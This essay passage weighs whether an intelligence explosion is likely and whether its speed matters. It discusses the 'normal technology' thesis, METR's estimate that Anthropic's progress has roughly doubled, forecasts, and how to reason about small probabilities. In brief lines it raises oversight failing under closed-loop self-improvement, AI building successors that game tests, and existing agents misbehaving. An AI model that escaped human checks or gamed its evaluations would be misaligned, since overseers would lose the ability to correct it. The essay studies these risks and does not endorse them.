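All of this assumes that fast progress in AI means fast change in the world. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three beliefs that often go together: that AI will soon automate its own improvement, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. A person could accept the first two and still doubt the third.

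The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for doubting it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's effects to take decades. They aren't predicting small effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Their reason is that a new technology has to get through several stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption happens when a person or organisation decides to use the product. Diffusion is its spread through the economy, which often depends on changes in habits, organisations and laws. Suppose a company invents a model that can turn Dana's spoken notes into accurate care records. Another company has to build an app that works on her phone. Her agency has to buy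 it, she has to get used to it, and the inspectors have to accept the records. The agency can give her fewer forms and more time with clients only after all these steps.

An intelligence explosion would directly speed up invention, but not the inspection of what is invented. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of the productivity gain from electricity until the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around small electric motors.

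Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reach nearly the same conclusion as Smith, that an explosion adds little, but for the opposite reason. Smith's challenge is that powerful AI is coming soon anyway, while they argue that even a very sudden advance would reach most people slowly.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its biggest disagreement was about the feedback loop. It expected AI to start recursively improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that their arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. It also disputed that advanced AI will spread slowly, because it thinks the boldest users set the pace rather than the most cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which still mostly rely on simple statistical methods that are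 decades old. The AI Futures Project pointed to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

That incident shows that some companies will release almost anything, but answering questions on social media is very different from running a hospital. A stronger point is that some users matter much more than others, above all AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, and nobody is better at using AI. If they immediately use it for their own research, an explosion could happen before the average hospital finishes its first trial of it.

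The two sides also disagree about why some applications take so long. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, which they say took more than two decades because engineers could expand their use only as fast as was safe. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay may come from how poorly today's AI learns from experience, and better AI could remove it. But teenagers have much the same bodies and life experience as the drivers examiners have already tested, whereas a new kind of driver would need time to earn people's trust even if it learned quickly.

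### A billion users and an ordinary economy

Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use the company's products every week. Few technologies have reached so many people so quickly.

The economy looks much more ordinary. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That is close to the average since the late 1940s. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), by the economist Jason Furman, estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent if the accompanying stock market boom is included. The smaller figure is worth a little under $300 for each American. Even that gain comes from building data centres, not from people using AI to work better,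 and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

Both sets of figures can be right, because a billion people can use an app without changing how factories work. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites a finding from August 2024 that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. People use it far more now, but trying a tool is still different from reorganising work around it. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian Lee Vinsel thinks people are taking up AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

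A much more capable AI might spread faster than today's AI has. Productivity may have hardly moved because organisations are slow to change, or because today's AI still can't do enough of the job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, yet he has long argued that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. If he is right, the lack of these abilities is holding the economy back, and an intelligence explosion might supply them. Organisations would have to change far less to use an AI that could learn a job by watching, as a new colleague does.

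The best evidence against Patel comes from programming, where AI has been capable and widely used. Narayanan wrote in 2026 that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but they still need people, and it is unclear whether their customers are better off. He expects the same in most office jobs. AI would take over any task that someone could specify, and people would do the vaguer work in between, which would keep limiting the pace. Programming is only one field, but AI faced the fewest obstacles there.

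A gradual start also doesn't guarantee a gradual finish. *ai is not normal technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that the effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The productivity figures for 2026 are good evidence about that year, but they would look much the same whether the economy was ten years from a sudden change or was never going to have one.

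### Harm can need fewer users than help

The argument about diffusion is stronger for some stakes than for others, because some require more people to act. A new heart drug needs a manufacturer, a regulator, a doctor and someone to pay before it can help Walter. AI might help a small group take over a country even if only that group and part of the army use it, and a cyberattack needs even fewer people.

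If diffusion is slow, a sudden advance could therefore expose ordinary people like Dana and Walter to some of its dangers years before it brings them most of its benefits. Some dangers would also take time to arrive, such as an army of robots, which would need factories. And some benefits could come quickly, since medical advice from a chatbot can reach Walter on the day a company releases it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is to make societies more resilient, for example by improving their defences before attackers get better tools. They also concede, in a footnote to their guide, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. In his 2026 note, Narayanan, a leading advocate of the slow view, argues that people can stay in control as long as they have enough points at which to check what AI is doing. He thinks this control could fail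 under "full RSI", in which AI improves itself in a closed loop, and that governments could regulate full RSI more easily than superintelligence in general.

### Which stakes depend on speed

The table sorts the main stakes by what would change if AI reached the same level of ability slowly, with people still doing much of the research.

| Stake | If AI reached the same ability slowly | Depends mainly on |
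|---|---|---|
| Time for workers and laws to adapt | Much more of it | Speed |
| Concentration of power | Smaller leads, so rivals could catch up more easily | Speed |
| Correcting errors in AI | More time, and more people in a position to notice | Speed and the feedback loop |
| Wages once machines can do all work | The same in the end, after a longer transition | Level of ability |
| New weapons | Equally destructive, with more time to build defences | Level of ability |
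| Extinction through an AI with the wrong goals | Equally deadly, but easier to prevent | Level of ability, though speed affects the odds |
| New medical treatments | The same treatments, later | Level of ability for the young, speed for the old |

Smith is right that an explosion would add hardly any kinds of harm or benefit that powerful AI couldn't bring on its own. But several of the harms become more likely when people have less time to respond, and Dana has more to fear from a bad decision that nobody can reverse than from one that voters can undo at the next election. Premise 2 therefore holds in a weaker form. How AI improves matters to her, mostly because it changes the odds of outcomes she would have reason to care about anyway.

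Speed matters more directly to Walter, because he has about twelve years left and how far AI advances in that time depends almost entirely on how fast it improves.

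## How likely an intelligence explosion is

The speed of an intelligence explosion matters to Dana and Walter only if there is a real chance of one. People who call the idea too speculative often conflate the objection that it probably won't happen with the objection that nobody should plan around something so uncertain. The first objection is factual, and there is now some evidence to test it against.

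### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI. Doubling their ability then doubles the amount of research they do each month. New work also builds on old work, so what counts is cumulative effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. Let r be the number of times AI ability doubles when cumulative effort doubles once:

ability = (cumulative effort)^r

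An explosion requires r above 1. Ability, and with it the pace of research, then grows faster than the stock of past work, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In both cases, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ability to grow a thousandfold |
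|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 years | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | Between 6 and 7 weeks | 4.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Nobody knows what r is for AI research. Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil, estimated it in 2024 for several kinds of software and got values on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. r may also change over time. If it stayed at 1.5, the equation would make ability infinite in less than five years, so in reality r must fall at some point as AI uses up the available improvements. The size of the explosion depends on how long r takes to fall.

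The model also leaves out computing power, which may be its most serious fault. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't quickly produce more chips. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labour then raises output by only 41 percent, and an explosion requires r to be above 2. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 12 percent longer than the last.

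One reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If it helps with experiments as much as with labour, the condition goes back to r above 1. That assumption seems too optimistic, because some ideas work in a small model but fail in a large one, and a laboratory can find this out only by running a large test. The correct condition is probably somewhere between the two.

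A formula this simple can show what people disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where the process would lead.

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. In a July note on the economics of the subject, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, observes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any case of AI helping to improve AI, while others reserve the term for strong feedback. AI already helps a good deal, so recursive self-improvement has begun by the looser definition. An explosion requires feedback strong enough that each doubling takes less time than the last.

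### Twice as fast inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from autumn 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

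Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. Anthropic keeps an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

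METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. AI was speeding up human researchers but had not replaced them. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

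Outsiders can't check the most important steps in this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers. The removed evidence includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful facts for judging whether the acceleration will continue. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

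The case is weaker on public information alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one sudden jump with the Mythos model and otherwise a steady pace of progress. He thinks the data on unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

A doubling of overall progress may imply a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. AI progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods must now be improving about three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range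 of two to three times. She then assumes, as in the example above, that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better methods. Labour must therefore have risen by a factor of four to nine, the square of the speed-up. Because the easy ideas are also running out faster, she suggests the factor today may be about ten.

She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which she finds surprisingly close. The match is less impressive than it looks, because her figure depends on assumptions that could easily make it five or twenty, and staff surveys are a poor guide. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the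 difficulty of estimating such things.

Cotra's assumption that experiments matter as much as labour implies a huge speed-up for researchers, but it also makes the condition for an explosion stricter. Under this assumption, labour must increase fourfold to double the pace at which methods improve, so an explosion requires r to be above 2 rather than above 1.

### Hours, tasks and leadership

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's published figures show that its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*.

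Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to the total, so the figure doesn't mean that research goes three times as fast. OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

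OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

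Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and that could distort the trend in either direction. They may assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also hold back tasks they know an agent can't do, which would make the agents look more capable than they are.

Anthropic has published an even steeper trend. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Anthropic's AI model Claude "led" more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. If that share kept rising at the same rate, the work would be fully automated by about the end of 2027. But Anthropic decides what counts as leading, and the first quarter of the work to be automated was presumably the easiest.

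### Why automated tasks may not add up to an explosion

Narayanan argues in a September 2026 note that automating tasks is not the same as making progress faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 50 to write the code and 50 to choose the question, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean. If AI writes the code instantly, the project takes 50 hours, half as long, and no further improvement in coding can shorten it. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 90 of the 100 hours, including most of the thinking and waiting.

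A laboratory could therefore have a record number of agents at work and be progressing twice as fast as before, yet still be far from an intelligence explosion. METR's figure is equally consistent with a one-time speed-up and with the start of an explosion. Later measurements should help distinguish the two. If Anthropic's progress is still about twice the old rate at the end of 2027, the change was probably a single step. If it has reached four or five times the old rate without a matching increase in computing power, doubts about an explosion will be much harder to defend.

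Thorstad made a more general case in 2024, before any of these measurements existed. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that a process with many necessary parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, and that growth runs into physical limits on energy and on how small components can be.

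The chip figures support him less clearly than they first seem to. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times. That would put r near 5, far above the level of 1 that an explosion needs. Chip progress did not explode, because people did the research and their number grew slowly. So ideas can get much harder to find while r stays above 1.

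Thorstad has a better argument against using chips as the measure, which is that more components are not the same as more intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. If each doubling of a machine's resources adds only a fixed amount to its research ability, then exponential growth in resources produces only steady growth in ability. How fast ability appears to grow then depends on how it is measured, and AI research has no agreed unit for it. The index METR used is a reasonable attempt, but a one-point gain on it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of discoveries.

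The writer Ramez Naam made a related objection in 2014. He argued that a company such as Intel is already a kind of superhuman intelligence, with tens of thousands of clever people using the latest computers to design better ones. That loop produced decades of steady improvement but no explosion. His example shows that a feedback loop alone is little evidence that an explosion will follow. But a company with an AI that can do research could make a million copies of it, given enough chips to run them, which Intel could not do with its best engineer.

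### Patel's case

Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026 he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. His forecast of superintelligence by 2030 depends on this prediction.

His case begins with AI's rapid progress in mathematics, up to solving the Millennium Prize problem. He accepts Ord's observation that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields, but replies that AI solved the problem without that ability. He also thinks that ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company is content with a training method that works, even if nobody can explain it.

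Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, but others had already identified its main ingredient. An AI researcher he knows thinks someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. Current AI is best at combining known ideas and testing the results over and over. But one example can't show how typical this is, and discoveries always look easier in hindsight.

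One reader who uses AI all day at work wrote to Patel that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argues that an intelligence explosion only requires AI to become very good at AI research. That would compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year. This is a fair reply, but it depends entirely on whether skill at AI research leads to skill at everything else.

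In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but doubts that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A system that builds its successor to score well on tests could produce one that is good at tests but not necessarily at other things.

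Another reader, Cindy Wu, made much the same point to Patel. An AI can only improve a score that someone has defined, and most of the work is finding scores that capture what people want. Patel replied that some good scores exist. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. They could even test whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Good results on these tests would be hard to fake, but they wouldn't show whether an AI could run Dana's agency for a year. Testing that would take about a year.

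Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without expertise in other fields. AI could presumably learn to do this too.

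The study covers only the first stage of training. In later stages, models practise realistic tasks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a ten-billion-dollar industry that hires experts to design these tasks. For a task in corporate finance, an expert sets up the documents, the spreadsheets and the standard for success. As long as AI needs these experts, they limit how fast the loop can run. But the blogger adds that AI agents can now help with this work, starting with interviewing the experts.

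### Evidence from companies that profit from belief in it

Much of the evidence so far comes from companies that gain if people believe it, since investors would pay more for a company whose product was about to start improving itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that METR published its assessment about two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. He describes METR as independent but close to the industry it monitors.

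Salvaggio also calls the assessment "commissioned by Anthropic". METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

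The charge of hype doesn't fit everything Anthropic has done. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under two, which a company trying to impress investors would have rounded up. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

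But Anthropic had a reason to give a low estimate. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, and crossing it is awkward for a company that says it takes the danger seriously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. A sceptic could point to the timing, but the wording is cautious, and based on her reading of METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

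A company's commercial interest is a good reason to give less weight to its own figures, especially ones it defines itself, such as the share of work that Claude leads. But it is not evidence that the figures are false. Tobacco companies had an interest in denying that smoking causes cancer, and other people's data and the companies' own internal documents exposed them. Mowshowitz supports a similar remedy, a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress order Anthropic to hand over what it knows. Some evidence can be checked without trusting the company. For example, a mathematician can check an AI's proof directly.

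### The forecasts

Several people who follow AI closely published new forecasts in November 2026. The forecasts are all uncertain, and they cover different events.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagreed most about whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips long enough to make ten years of progress in perhaps six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence that it could. Kokotajlo thinks that AI will probably take over AI research completely in 2027, and that progress will then speed up a lot.

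Paul Christiano, long known for expecting a gradual takeoff, now sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier. Its members all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Mowshowitz thinks 2027 is slightly too soon (2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

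| Forecaster | Event | When | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | An explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | Within a year | About 33% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | In 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

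The forecasts from Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies did, an explosion would be less likely. Its probability could then be low because people had taken a real danger seriously.

Five similar forecasts are also weaker evidence than they appear. The forecasters read each other's work, appear on the same podcasts and were mostly reacting to the same METR assessment. None of them can cite that assessment's best evidence. People who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to make forecasts about it. Forecasts in this field have a poor record, starting with Good, who thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century.

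Recent forecasting mistakes have instead been underestimates. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI risk researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Less than three months before METR reported, even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group now infers from METR's figures. The group concluded that its model had been too cautious. That is probably right, but a result that seemed so unlikely beforehand is also more likely to be a measurement error. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wide enough that the true speed-up could be well below 1.7.

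There is now fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence that this speedup will sustain itself long enough to produce an explosion. This is because people outside the companies can't see what is known about bottlenecks, and no one has measured r for research done entirely by AI. The evidence therefore doesn't justify confidence that an explosion will come in 2027.

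Confidence that an intelligence explosion won't happen is hard to justify. Erdil expects AI to take until about 2040 to automate all work, and he doubts the central step in Kokotajlo's argument. Yet in their conversation he gave that step a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years. Someone who thinks the whole field is overexcited could halve his lower figure and still have 5 percent.

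## How probable a danger must be before it deserves concern

A sceptic who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 5 percent still has to decide what to do about it. Some sceptics would do nothing because they think the chance is too small. Others would object that the 5 percent is only a guess, or that nobody could ever test it. People use the word "speculative" for all three objections, but the objections are different. A probability can be tiny and precisely known, like the chance of winning a lottery, or large and poorly known, like the chance that a new friendship will last.

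### Pascal's mugging

Insurers and other risk professionals often use expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. By this method, a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000. The results become strange when the probability is tiny and the outcome is enormous.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a story about the mathematician Blaise Pascal. A mugger without a gun asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds ten livres, enough for one happy day. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in ten quadrillion, so the mugger offers him a thousand quadrillion days. The offer then has an expected value of a hundred happy days in exchange for one. Because Pascal is committed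 to maximising expected value, he hands over the wallet.

However small a probability Pascal had named, the mugger could have offset it by promising more. Arguments about AI can work the same way if they count everyone who might ever live. With 10^58 possible lives at stake, a one in 10^50 chance of saving them would count as much as saving a hundred million people for certain. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story with a stranger in a pub who wants a free pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic.

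The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists some suggested thresholds. Monton's is one in two quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people can differ. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignore.

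*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends the seemingly absurd conclusion that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a modest benefit for certain. One of its arguments proceeds in small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999 percent seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. If every step is an improvement, then after enough steps a minute chance of saving an astronomical number of people must be better than certainly saving one. Anyone who rejects this has to say that at some point no increase in the number of lives saved, however large, can make up for a very slightly lower chance of saving them.

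Some people would say that, as Wilkinson admits, and *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives them a good reason. In its example, the devil visits someone with one year to live and offers her a 99.9 percent chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. She accepts. He then offers a hundred years at slightly worse odds, and the trades continue in the same way. After about 50,000 of them, each of which looked sensible, her chance of surviving is less than one in 10^21.

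Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites research in which many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. That is a useful warning, but 1 percent is vastly more likely than one in ten quadrillion. He also grants that a person choosing only for herself, with one short life, may reasonably care about how that life actually goes rather than how such gambles turn out on average. Dana can therefore reasonably turn down both the devil and the mugger.

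Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to justify refusing the mugger without giving up expected value. Their "many muggers" response resembles an old objection to Pascal's Wager, his argument that people should believe in God in case God exists. For every god who might reward belief, one can imagine another who would punish it. Similarly, someone might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. This response works well against magic, where there is no evidence for one possibility over the other, but less well against a danger for which there is some evidence.

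### The same odds as a road crash

Dana doesn't need to settle that dispute if the probabilities that concern her are much larger. Suppose she thinks an intelligence explosion has a 20 percent chance of happening in her lifetime and, if it happens, a 5 percent chance of killing her. Her chance of dying that way is then 1 percent. The National Safety Council's *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose* puts an American's lifetime chance of dying in a motor-vehicle crash at 1 in 101, based on deaths in 2024. The table compares other guesses with other causes of death from the same list.

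| Chance of an explosion | Chance that it would kill her | Combined risk | American lifetime risks of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1 in 100 | Motor-vehicle crash, 1 in 101 |
| 5% | 5% | 1 in 400 | Being killed as a pedestrian, 1 in 492 |
| 5% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 | Fire or smoke, 1 in 1,365; choking on food, 1 in 2,367 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | Accidental gun discharge, 1 in 9,567 |

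Even the probability in the third row is five times Buffon's threshold and a trillion times Monton's. Dana would have to put at least one of the two chances under 1 percent to get below Buffon's threshold.

She could also bring the risk below her threshold by dividing it up. A 1 percent risk over fifty years is only about one in two million on any day. But the daily risk of dying on the road is even smaller, and someone who ignored every daily risk below one in 10,000 would never wear a seat belt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests adding neighbouring possibilities together before applying a threshold. That seems right, though someone still has to decide how many to add.

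The comparison with road deaths has limits. The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* explains that its figures are lifetime averages from birth, and that a person's own risk depends on where she lives and how much she drives. Walter's risk from AI is smaller than Dana's because he has less time left. If the 20 percent chance of an explosion were spread evenly over fifty years, he would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing one and about a 1 in 400 chance of dying from it. Heart disease kills one American in six, and Walter already has a heart condition, so he should worry about his heart first.

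Most people wear seat belts and accept speed limits because of the risk of fatal crashes, but they still drive to work and don't think about crashes all day. A similar amount of concern about AI would fit easily into an ordinary life.

Someone could accept all this and reply that her own chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* considers this the strongest objection from small probabilities to concern for the far future, but answers it with an example. An asteroid is approaching, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it, though together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignored tiny chances, nobody would fire and the asteroid would strike. The example shows that people have to judge some efforts together, but not that any such effort exists for AI or that Dana could usefully join it.

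### Numbers that somebody made up

The road figure comes from counting deaths, but there have been no intelligence explosions from which to count them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". A government that hears "5 percent" may treat the number as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that governments have to set priorities, and don't worry much about an alien invasion.

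Karnofsky had raised a related problem years earlier in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), written for a group that evaluates charities. Suppose one restaurant has three reviews that average 5 stars, and another has 200 reviews that average 4.75. Nearly everyone would trust the second score more. A beer-rating website deals with this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70:

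(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97

(200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) / 210 = 4.70

The imaginary reviews are a simple version of what statisticians call a prior, which is what someone believed before seeing new evidence. The weaker the evidence, the closer the final estimate should stay to the prior. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to work out the general formula. If promises become less reliable as they get larger, the formula gives a promise of size X an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). A promise of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a promise of 100 about 0.01, so the mugger can no longer win by promising more.

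This result depends on a bell-curve prior, which makes an outcome ten times the usual spread practically impossible. Bell curves describe people's heights well, but not the effects of inventions, because a few inventions have changed far more than all the rest.

Dana can still use the basic idea. Suppose a forecaster tells her that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 percent. She believes that about 1 in 100 such warnings come true, and gives that prior five times as much weight as the forecast. Her estimate is (20 + 5 × 1)/6, or about 4 percent. If she believed that only 1 in 1,000 came true and gave that prior fifty times as much weight as the forecast, her estimate would be about 0.5 percent. Using a weighted geometric mean instead gives lower results, 1.6 and 0.1 percent. She should discount the forecast heavily in each case, but none of these estimates is close to zero.

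Choosing the prior is the hard part, as Karnofsky acknowledges for charities. Dana could compare AI with past scares about new technology, most of which proved largely unfounded, or with the arrival of more capable species, which has often gone badly for less capable ones. Past false alarms about human extinction are also less reassuring than they seem, because no one would be left to record a true one.

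GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* sets out a common reply to people who dismiss the danger because the numbers are so uncertain. If Dana doesn't trust her reasoning, she shouldn't let it lead her to a probability extremely close to 0 or 1. Giving a hard, disputed claim a chance of less than one in a million usually takes great confidence, which she lacks.

The reply is sound for AI, but it doesn't hold for every claim. Bostrom's mugger uses it too, when he reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible". If every claim deserved at least one chance in a million, Pascal would have to pay. A claim needs some evidence to deserve that probability, and the measured speed-up in AI research and the misbehaviour of existing AI agents are evidence of a kind the mugger doesn't have. The reply also applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster, because they are just as confident about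 an equally hard question.

Uncertainty about the danger of superintelligence doesn't make it safe to do nothing about it. If nobody can estimate the risk, we can't know that it is low enough to go ahead with building it.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

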